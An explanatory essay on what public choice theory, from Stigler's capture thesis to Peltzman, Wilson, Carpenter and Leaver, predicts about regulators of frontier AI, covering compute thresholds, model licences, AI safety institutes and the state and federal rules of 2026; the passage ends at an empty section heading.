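# What public choice theory predicts about frontier AI regulators, and how its predictions fared in other licensed industries

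## What are capture, compute thresholds, model licences and AI safety institutes?

Public choice theory is the study of politics and government on the assumption that voters, officials, politicians and firms pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have used it to explain why governments regulate some industries heavily and others hardly at all, and why rules meant to protect the public sometimes enrich the companies they regulate. Its best-known idea about regulators is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

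Capture comes up often in arguments about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, but critics use the word to mean nearly opposite things. Some say that these companies want strict rules because they would shut out rivals. Others say that the companies have talked governments out of regulating them properly.

### Self-interest in politics

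*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is the founding text of public choice theory. It assumes that people have the same motives in government as in markets, whereas economists of the time tended to assume that people served their own interests in markets and the public interest in government. The theory does not require officials to be corrupt. An official may want a promotion, a bigger staff or a year without scandal, and a politician wants to win the next election. Public choice theorists try to work out what rules such people will write and how hard they will enforce them.

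Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains who tends to win fights over regulation. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms, each firm gains $20 million on average and will gladly pay for a lobbyist. Each customer loses a dollar, which is worth less than the time it takes to read the bill, and would benefit from other people's campaigning whether or not she joined in. So the firms organise and the customers mostly don't. The rule gives the firms a rent, which is income above what they would earn in a competitive market. Tullock pointed out in 1967 that the damage goes beyond the transfer, since firms also spend money winning and defending rents, and that spending produces nothing anyone wants to buy.

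George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this kind of reasoning to regulatory agencies in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply in exchange for votes and money. He argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that any trade with enough political power will use the state to control who may enter it. His evidence came from state limits on the weight of trucks and from occupational licences. Later economists turned the argument into formal models.

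Stigler was attacking the public interest theory of regulation, which descends from the work of the British economist A. C. Pigou. It holds that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as when a factory's smoke falls on people who never bought anything from it, a monopolist overcharges, or a patient cannot judge whether a pill works. This theory predicts the strictest rules where the uncorrected harm would be worst, while Stigler's predicts them where some well-organised group has the most to gain.

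Advocates of regulating frontier AI usually argue that it serves the public interest. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that the capabilities then spread quickly to others. It also argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, because the harm would fall on the public at large. Its co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which a public choice economist would notice, but their affiliations do not make the argument wrong. A company can ask for a rule that both raises its profits and prevents a disaster. This is one reason capture is hard to prove, since an observer has to show both that the industry steered the rule and that the rule left the public worse off.

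Capture can also tighten or loosen regulation. Entry-barrier capture makes rules stricter or more expensive to follow, so that incumbents (established firms) face fewer entrants (firms trying to join the market). Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement to reduce the burden on the industry.

### Regulating prices and regulating safety

Much of the classic evidence for capture concerns economic regulation, meaning government control of prices and entry to a market, whereas AI proposals concern safety. The American airline industry illustrates the difference because it once had a separate agency for each. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airline could fly which route and what it could charge. From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration decided whether an aircraft was fit to fly. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the Board's control of fares and routes but left the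 safety rules in place.

When the Board kept a new airline out of the market, passengers paid higher fares and got, at best, a more stable industry. A safety agency that refuses to certify an aircraft also keeps a product off the market, but some of those refusals prevent crashes. High prices and few newcomers are therefore strong evidence against an economic regulator but much weaker evidence against a safety regulator, whose critics also have to estimate how many accidents the rule prevented. This is difficult, and for rare catastrophes there may be almost no data.

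A safety regulator can approve something harmful (a wrongful approval) or block or delay something beneficial (a wrongful refusal). An agency controlled by the industry might be expected to approve too much, while one that fears bad publicity might refuse too much. Regulators that set air fares face no close equivalent of either mistake.

Hardly anyone in the AI debate wants an agency to set the price of chatbot subscriptions or decide how many AI companies a country needs, so the record of airline and trucking regulation applies only in part. It applies to the extent that safety rules impose fixed costs, such as audits, paperwork and months of waiting, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one.

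### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.)

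To train a language model, a developer runs text through a network of adjustable numbers, the parameters, measures how badly the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the way forward, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the correction travels back. This gives a standard estimate:

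training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 8,000 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

Compute became a stand-in for capability partly because bigger training runs generally produced more capable models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as training compute grows. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous skills need a model to test. And because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify frontier models, but warned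 that regulators would have to refine it because better data and algorithms also improve models.

That warning has held up. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to training done after the main stage. He also expected any fixed threshold to cover smaller firms eventually, as it becomes cheaper to train models that were once at the frontier, and he preferred to regulate companies rather than models.

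New York's RAISE Act combines the two approaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

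### Licences

A licence is government permission that a firm needs before it may operate or release a product. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. A model licence would apply the same principle to AI. Anderljung and colleagues listed licences for deploying frontier models, and potentially for developing them, as one of several options.

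The closest recent proposal in Congress stops a little short of licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. A power to block is weaker than a licence in one important respect, because if the agency does nothing the model is released, whereas under a licence it stays unreleased. An official who dislikes making decisions will therefore produce wrongful refusals under licensing and wrongful approvals under a blocking power.

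### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. It usually has no power to block a model. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small division of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it was using the name CAISSI, which, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

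CAISI tests models before their release, by agreement with the developers. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for such tests since 2024 and that many other leading companies followed in May 2026. An institute that tests by agreement depends on the companies for access to their models and on its government for money and staff.

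### The rules at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the binding rules were few and mostly about disclosure. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier duties for models classed as posing systemic risk, a classification tied to training compute. In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier AI, which John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), described as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's SB 53 was already in force. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) noted that it took effect in January 2026 and that the Illinois law starts in 2027. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state had set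 up a team to enforce it. The Illinois law goes furthest, as it will require large developers to have yearly independent audits as well as risk frameworks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

The federal government had no general licence for AI models, at least on paper. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary review of the most advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The review could last up to 30 days, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered.

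Observers disagree about how voluntary the review is. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The same month OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted, which RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, attributed to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, both concluded that the country had acquired an unacknowledged licensing system. That seems a fair description of how officials treated those models, but not of the law. A writer at Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a permit scheme without authority from Congress. Secrecy is the larger difficulty for anyone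 who wants to know whom the system favours, because outsiders cannot compare how it treats different companies.

### Three rival expectations

Public choice theory makes more than one forecast for regulators of this kind. Stigler's version predicts that the rules will protect incumbents. If so, the largest developers should ask for licences and costly duties, the burden should fall most heavily on entrants, and the number of companies at the frontier should shrink or stop growing because of the rules, not just because training is expensive. New York's revenue test seems to count against this view, since it spares small companies the heaviest duties.

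Another expectation is that industry will weaken the rules. Developers would then lobby against binding duties, or accept them after lawmakers had removed the costly parts. The signs would be late start dates, small fines and few inspections. Chip Dispatch gives New York's maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This fits the expectation better, since $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that has to register. But a small fine is only weak evidence, because legislators who know little about a new technology might also start gently out of caution, without any lobbying.

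Officials may also be driven less by the industry than by their own interests, such as larger budgets, safer careers or freedom from blame, or by the interests of the politicians above them. According to PBS News, CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Regulators with these motives could treat one company harshly and another leniently for reasons that have little to do with safety or with what the industry as a whole wants. Companies might then put more effort into staying on good terms with the administration than into shaping the rules.

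## Why might a regulator end up serving the firms it regulates?

Olson's argument holds even when the losses are big enough to notice. Suppose a new rule lets five firms raise their prices, so that each firm gains $2 billion a year and 130 million households lose $100 each. The firms gain $10 billion and the households lose $13 billion, a net loss of $3 billion. Many people would spend an evening writing letters if that were sure to get their $100 back, but one household's letters hardly affect the outcome. If they raise the chance of repeal by one in a million, they are worth a hundredth of a cent to that household. A firm that can raise the chance of keeping the rule by one percentage point gains $20 million on average.

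The households could pool their money, and a dollar from each would fund a formidable campaign, but each has a reason to let its neighbours pay. Olson called people who do this free riders. Five firms have less trouble with free riding, because each has a large stake and the others will notice if it doesn't pay. Large groups that do organise often offer their members something outsiders cannot have, such as insurance or a professional journal. The argument leaves out people who campaign from conviction, so it explains the size of the environmental movement poorly.

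### What industries want from the state

Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than its customers, according to ProMarket (2021), the magazine of a University of Chicago research centre named after Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he listed four things that an industry may use this advantage to seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers wanted the government to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

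Stigler expected every powerful industry to seek control over entry, because it keeps the gains among the firms already there. The American oil industry, for example, had obtained limits on imports that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased it just as much. Stigler's explanation was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every company that entered the business to collect it.

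A legislator who refuses such favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies. Voters who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies or surplus naval shipyards seldom vote on any one of those issues, and they don't form a coalition that would keep the legislator in office.

Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He compared 48 states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The effect of road surfaces fits the public interest theory equally well, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. It is harder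 to defend the rule in Texas and Louisiana that let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the train.

Stigler's evidence on occupational licences was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members and if more of them lived in big cities, where organising is easier. Across 11 occupations, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he predicted. He said the results were not robust.

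He also thought that politics limits what an industry can get from regulation. One limit is that small firms have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their sales. Under the oil import programme, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent. An industry can therefore benefit from regulation even if its largest firms, usually assumed to gain the most, do relatively badly.

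A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" listed overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses, chiefly because Stigler wrote that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule". His theory became known as "regulatory capture", but the article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

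### Why capture is usually partial

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, published a more careful version in 1976. His regulator wants political support, M, which depends on the price that customers pay, p, and the profit that the industry earns, π. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. Profit itself depends on the price, so π = f(p). The regulator gets the most support at the price where

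M_p + M_π f′(p) = 0

Here M_p is the support lost when the price rises slightly and profit stays the same, M_π is the support gained from slightly more profit, and f′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from customers as it would gain from the industry.

The regulator never strikes this balance at the price a monopolist would charge. Profit peaks at that price, so f′(p) is zero and a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing. Customers still welcome the cut, so the regulator lowers the price.

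Suppose a product costs $20 to make and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600, while competition would push the price down to $20 and profit to zero. Suppose also that a regulator gains one unit of support for each dollar of industry profit and loses 40 for each dollar on the price. The regulator's best price is then $40, at which the industry earns $1,200, or three-quarters of the monopoly profit. If each dollar on the price lost the regulator 80 units of support instead, it would set the price at $20 and the industry would earn no profit. How far a regulator favours its industry therefore depends on how strongly firms react to profit and customers react to price, with complete capture as the extreme case.

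Peltzman's model of price regulation can also describe a safety regulator if the price is replaced by the level of risk the regulator allows. Companies save money when rules are laxer, at least up to a point, and the public dislikes risk, so the regulator would choose a standard somewhat stricter than the one the industry prefers. But customers see a price whenever they pay it, whereas hardly anyone can tell whether the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Until something goes wrong, a regulator may lose little support by allowing more risk, so the standard drifts towards what the industry wants. After an accident, it may become much stricter.

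Becker (1983), *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, replaced the single regulator with a contest between groups that press for subsidies and groups that pay for them. The key quantity in the model is the deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains. This was $3 billion in the invented example above. If it trebled, each household would lose about $146 while the firms gained no more than before, so households would have more reason to fight. Becker concluded that favours meet more resistance when their deadweight cost is higher. A rule that corrects a market failure has an advantage in the contest because it creates more gains than losses. Selfish groups can therefore produce regulation that serves the public, but only if the people who would gain from it can organise.

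In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who benefits and who bears the burden, and argued that each combination produces a different kind of politics.

| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Client politics: the organised group usually gets its way, as with occupational licences |
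| **Many gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: a campaigner or a scandal overcomes the resistance of industry, as with car safety in the 1960s | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise and public opinion matters most, as with Social Security |

Stigler's theory is mainly about client politics. The American car safety law of 1966 is a problem for it, because a handful of manufacturers had strong reasons to stop the law and failed. Campaigners such as Ralph Nader had made car safety so prominent that politicians could win votes by opposing the industry. But such public attention tends to fade, and the manufacturers were still there when the agency wrote the detailed standards.

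### Useful allies and expensive rules

Industries seldom have to argue for a favour alone. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 using laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to contribute. The two groups didn't need to coordinate or even know they were allies.

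If Yandle was right, sincere campaigners have more influence over whether a rule exists, and the people who profit from it have more influence over its form. American clean air law seems to fit. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmentalists got cleaner air, and Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal kept customers who might otherwise have switched to Western coal.

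A company may welcome a rule that costs it money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. If a safety rule costs every company $30 million a year, it takes 0.3 percent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $60 million. If the small company leaves the market and the large one can then charge 1 percent more without losing sales, the large one gains $100 million and comes out $70 million ahead. It does this without first taking the heavy losses of a price war. The large company can also gain if no one leaves, as long as the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own costs.

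A rule that favours large firms may still do good on balance. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises later work in which Peltzman gave safety tests for new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 as examples. He linked Dodd-Frank to the disappearance of many small banks.

### Influence through information and outlook

In the explanations so far, the regulator knowingly serves the firms and gains something from it. Legal scholars have described ways an honest agency could also end up serving the firms it regulates.

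Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that companies can overwhelm an agency with information. American law requires agencies to consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, however long. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send studies, memos, petitions and threats of appeal until an overstretched staff gives in. Public interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, leaving nobody to tell the agency which details matter. Wagner thought the problem was worst in highly technical fields and could arise even if no company intended it.

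Wagner and two co-authors later counted contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it proposed limits on toxic air pollution for more than 100 industries. Companies and their trade groups averaged 170 contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, objected in *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* that the law required the agency to survey the industry, because it had to base each limit on the cleanest 12 percent of plants. The objection is fair for 86 of the 170 contacts. The remaining 84 are still 120 times the public interest groups' average, although a count cannot show whether the contacts changed the rules.

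A shared outlook with industry may sway regulators as much as the documents firms submit. Kwak (2014) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In one psychology experiment he cited, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them at random. In another, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were close to random.

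Kwak applied the idea of cultural capture to American bank regulators in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In the 1990s a California customer sued Citibank over late fees that state law forbade. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, which put them beyond the reach of California law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but it kept the core of the proposal. The officials may have sincerely believed that uniform rules made credit cheaper. On Kwak's account, bankers did not need to offer officials anything if the officials already thought like bankers.

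Cultural capture is hard to prove because almost any belief a regulator holds has several possible causes. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak 2016) fully concedes this, noting how hard it would be to find data on, say, whether regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. The experiments show that group loyalty and status affect how people behave in games, but they cannot show how much either affected banking policy.

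### Can the theory be wrong?

When firms seek to raise their rivals' costs, the result is capture that creates barriers to entry. A regulator's reliance on firms for information, or a shared outlook with them, can lead either to that or to corrosive capture, which weakens rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, suspected that cultural capture more often weakens rules, because all the firms in an industry can agree that they want lower costs, while a barrier to entry may divide them by helping some and hurting others. They also observed that Stigler and his predecessors worried mainly about barriers to entry, but that most of the plausible cases in recent decades were corrosive, with agencies barely using their powers or banks picking the most lenient regulator.

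One objection is that nothing could count against the theory if strict rules are evidence that incumbents are shutting out rivals and lax rules are evidence that incumbents have won over the agency. Stigler strengthened this objection by arguing that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

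Carpenter and Moss gave examples of researchers who had too readily inferred capture from the fact that a rule favored some firms. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and Southern industries more heavily, and concluded that large firms elsewhere were using regulation to hurt their competitors. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that big textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he thought this was because the limits kept out new competitors. He may have been right, but Congress also finds it hard to change anything, and the public may have liked the rule.

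They proposed a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence its regulator, or benefited from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss pointed out that it proves only what Olney expected. They thought the Civil Aeronautics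 Board, the former airline regulator, came closest to meeting their standard for proving capture, but even there they found the industry's role hard to prove.

Capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Stigler's followers often argued for deregulation based on signs of industry influence alone, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

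The hardest part of applying Carpenter and Moss's standard is saying what the public interest required. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested using the aims of laws that Congress had passed and the courts had upheld. This works when an agency quietly ignores its mandate, but not when the industry shaped the law itself, as Stigler thought the railways had done with limits on truck weights. The standard also requires intent, so it leaves out the accidental information capture that Wagner described, which would hurt the public just as much. Carpenter and Moss accepted that their standard would miss some real cases because they thought false accusations were the more common mistake.

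Their standard addresses the complaint about individual cases, since a researcher can now look for capture and fail to find it. It doesn't predict whether an industry will seek strict or weak rules, but the models above give some guidance. Incumbents have most reason to seek strict rules when newcomers threaten to undercut them, when compliance costs roughly the same for large and small firms, and when some kind of regulation is coming anyway. They have most reason to seek weak rules when the cost of compliance grows with their sales, when newcomers are no threat, and when few outsiders are watching. An industry that regularly did the opposite would be evidence against the theory.

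### What this implies for frontier AI

There are few frontier AI companies, so they can organise easily. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a legal scholar's case against most new AI legislation, applies Olson and Stigler and predicts that the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them. The small number of companies raises the risk of both kinds of capture, but they won't necessarily want the same rules. A duty that one can meet cheaply may be ruinous for another, and each may lobby for the version that suits its own business. They also face organised opponents. Stigler found that members of licensed occupations were less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to resist anything that raises the cost of labour. Businesses that buy AI services have the same reason to resist rules that would leave them with two or three suppliers.

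Few people have expertise in frontier AI, and many of them work for the companies. An agency that relies on the companies to explain how a model works risks the problems Wagner and Kwak described. This would usually favour weaker rules, because the companies know best which tests are expensive and which results look bad. But if the engineers who advise the agency are more worried about AI than the average voter, the agency may adopt their worries along with their technical assumptions, which could lead to stricter rules.

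The possible victims of a serious AI accident are spread across whole populations and do not know who they are, so they are even harder to organise than the 130 million households. The would-be customers of a company that a licensing rule kept from starting are no easier to organise. Both kinds of capture would therefore meet little resistance from the people they hurt most.

Public attention is the main force working against capture. Members of the US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024, by a count that Dickinson cited. In Peltzman's terms, letting companies take risks loses more political support when the public is paying attention. Attention can also turn AI safety into the kind of entrepreneurial politics that produced the car safety law. It should therefore reduce corrosive capture. It offers less protection against entry barriers, because voters who want strict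 rules are unlikely to ask whether a cheaper rule would keep them equally safe, and their demands give a company that wants to exclude rivals a respectable argument.

Journalists and voters also follow the passage of a law more closely than the technical standards that come afterwards, where scarce expertise matters most. The theory therefore predicts that AI laws will look stricter when legislators pass them than when agencies apply them, and that the surviving duties will be ones that large developers can afford. The theory would be in doubt if agencies wrote demanding technical standards over the objections of large developers, or if those developers consistently opposed fixed costs that fell mainly on their smaller rivals.

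## What do regulators want for themselves?

A regulator can serve the public badly even if no company tries to influence it, because its staff and the politicians who oversee it have aims of their own.

### Bigger budgets or better jobs

*Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), by the American economist William Niskanen, offers the best-known theory of what officials want. Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to maximise its budget, because salary, staff, prestige and power tend to grow with it. The bureau can usually get more than it should because it knows its costs and the legislature does not.

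Suppose that an inspection costs a bureau $60,000, and that the legislature values the first inspection at $100,000 and each further one at $1,000 less. A legislature that knew the cost would buy about 40 inspections for $2.4 million. These would be worth about $3.2 million, a gain of $800,000. The bureau would rather make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 inspections for $4.8 million. Since 80 inspections are worth about $4.8 million, the legislature has no reason to refuse, but it gains nothing. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that this works only if the bureau also exaggerates the cost of smaller programmes. Otherwise the legislature would pick one of those.

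Legislators can bargain too. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, argued that a committee can hide how much it values a service and make the bureau state its prices first. The bureau then doesn't know how large a budget the committee would accept, and the waste may disappear.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large budgets. An official gains little from money that goes straight to pensioners or contractors, and a bigger staff means more management and more chances of a scandal. In his bureau-shaping model, senior officials prefer a small, elite office that does interesting work close to ministers, and they push routine work out to other bodies. From 1988 Britain moved much of its civil service into separate executive agencies, as the model would predict, although ministers had their own reasons for the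 change.

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected tests of Niskanen's theory. Officials usually asked for more money, but the evidence that they got it, or that bigger budgets helped their careers, was much weaker. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), in the same volume, cited an estimate that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth of government. Ambitious bureaucrats could account for some of the rest, but so could other factors that the estimate left out.

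Later evidence gave Niskanen's theory less support. The political scientist Julie Dolan found that senior American federal executives wanted less spending than the public did in most broad areas. This held even for the work of their own departments, according to a summary by CronoDAS, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. Survey answers may not show how officials would act, but some officials have turned down real resources. James Q. Wilson described how J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades because he feared it would corrupt his agents, even though it would have brought the bureau more staff and money. Budgets matter to officials, but many will give up some money for work they can control and do well.

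### Why officials fear wrongful approval

If an official approves a product that kills people, the victims can be identified, their families can hire lawyers, and a legislative committee will want to know who signed the approval. If she refuses a product that would have saved lives, the people who die without it usually never learn that it could have saved them. She can also reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, but withdrawing an approval does not undo the deaths it caused.

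An official who thinks this way approves a product only if

pB > w(1 − p)H

Here p is the chance that the product is safe, B is its benefit if it is safe, H is the harm if it is not, and w is the extra weight that she puts on visible harm. At w = 1 she counts harms and benefits equally. Rearranging gives the chance of safety that she requires:

p > wH / (B + wH)

Suppose an official weighs harm w times as heavily as benefit, and a product's benefit if safe equals its harm if unsafe. She approves it only if the chance that it is safe is above 50 percent when w = 1, or above 80 percent when w = 4. If the benefit and harm are each $1 billion and the chance is 70 percent, approval has an expected gain of $400 million ($700 million minus $300 million). An official with w = 4 still refuses, because she treats the $300 million of expected harm as $1.2 billion.

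A demanding standard doesn't prove that officials are protecting themselves. An official who requires a 90 percent chance of safety might be giving visible harm nine times the weight of an equal benefit, or the harm might really be nine times as large as the benefit. Telling these apart requires an independent estimate of the harm, and for advanced AI those estimates differ enormously.

The weight can also fall below 1 when the harm would take decades to appear, or when the people waiting for a product are well organised and angry. If w = 0.25 and the benefit and harm are equal, the official approves any product with more than a 20 percent chance of being safe. Critics of American drug regulation have complained of both too much caution and too much haste.

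### Reputation and complaints

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the Food and Drug Administration, argues that agencies manage this problem by protecting their reputation for competence and honesty among legislators, judges, scientists, companies and the public. A good reputation gives an agency power because companies obey it without a lawsuit and legislators defer to it. An agency known for protecting people has the most to lose from a wrongful approval, so its officials will tend to have a high w.

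A regulator's concern for its reputation can also produce decisions that look like favours to established firms. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns more about a product the longer it waits but faces growing pressure from people who want the product. It approves when further evidence is no longer worth the wait. The first treatment for a disease creates the most pressure, because patients have nothing else. Once it is on sale, they have less reason to campaign for the next one, so the first company gets a faster decision than its later rivals even though the regulator has no wish to help it.

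Fear of criticism can also make a regulator too lenient. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models an official who regulates the price of, say, electricity. She wants to do a good job but also wants colleagues and future employers to think well of her. She should cut the price if the company's costs have fallen and otherwise leave it alone, but only the company knows its costs for certain. The company makes it known that it will protest publicly if she cuts the price by mistake but will say nothing if she mistakenly leaves it high.

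Suppose that half of all officials are able and judge costs correctly 90 percent of the time, while the other half are right only 60 percent of the time. Outsiders can't tell which kind an official is, so they judge by results. If every official follows her own judgement:

- one who leaves the price alone has, in outsiders' eyes, a 50 percent chance of being able;
- one who correctly cuts it has a 60 percent chance;
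- one who wrongly cuts it has a 20 percent chance.

When her evidence points to a price cut, the weaker official can expect a rating of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20, or 44 percent, if she cuts the price, and 50 percent if she does nothing. The able official can expect 56 percent from a cut, so she makes it. Weaker officials who care enough about their reputations will sometimes leave the price too high. They won't do so every time, because then any price cut would mark an official as able, and they would want to make one.

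Leaver tested the model on the American state commissions that regulate electricity companies. Commissioners with short terms need the good opinion of outsiders sooner, so they should be more reluctant to review prices when costs are falling. A theory in which companies bribe regulators predicts the opposite, because a long term gives them time to build a corrupt relationship. The data fit Leaver's model better. Moving from a five-year term to a six-year term raised the estimated chance of a review in a given year by about six percentage points on average, and by twelve when operating costs were lowest. The longer term was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household.

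This is good evidence against capture by bribery but not against every kind of capture. A commissioner who hopes to work for an electricity company also has more reason to please it when her term is short. Leaver set this explanation aside because laws had largely stopped staff from moving between regulators and the firms they regulate (the "revolving door").

Worried officials may be too strict, as in Carpenter's theory, or too soft, as in Leaver's model, depending on which mistakes become public. Drug companies complain about refusals, but a drug that injures people can destroy an agency's good name. When an electricity price is slightly too high, hardly anyone notices. Leaver's model can produce either result, since weaker officials would become too tough if a critic exposed only lenient mistakes. If outsiders could judge every decision, the bias would vanish, because officials would have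 no safe choice.

### How politicians control agencies

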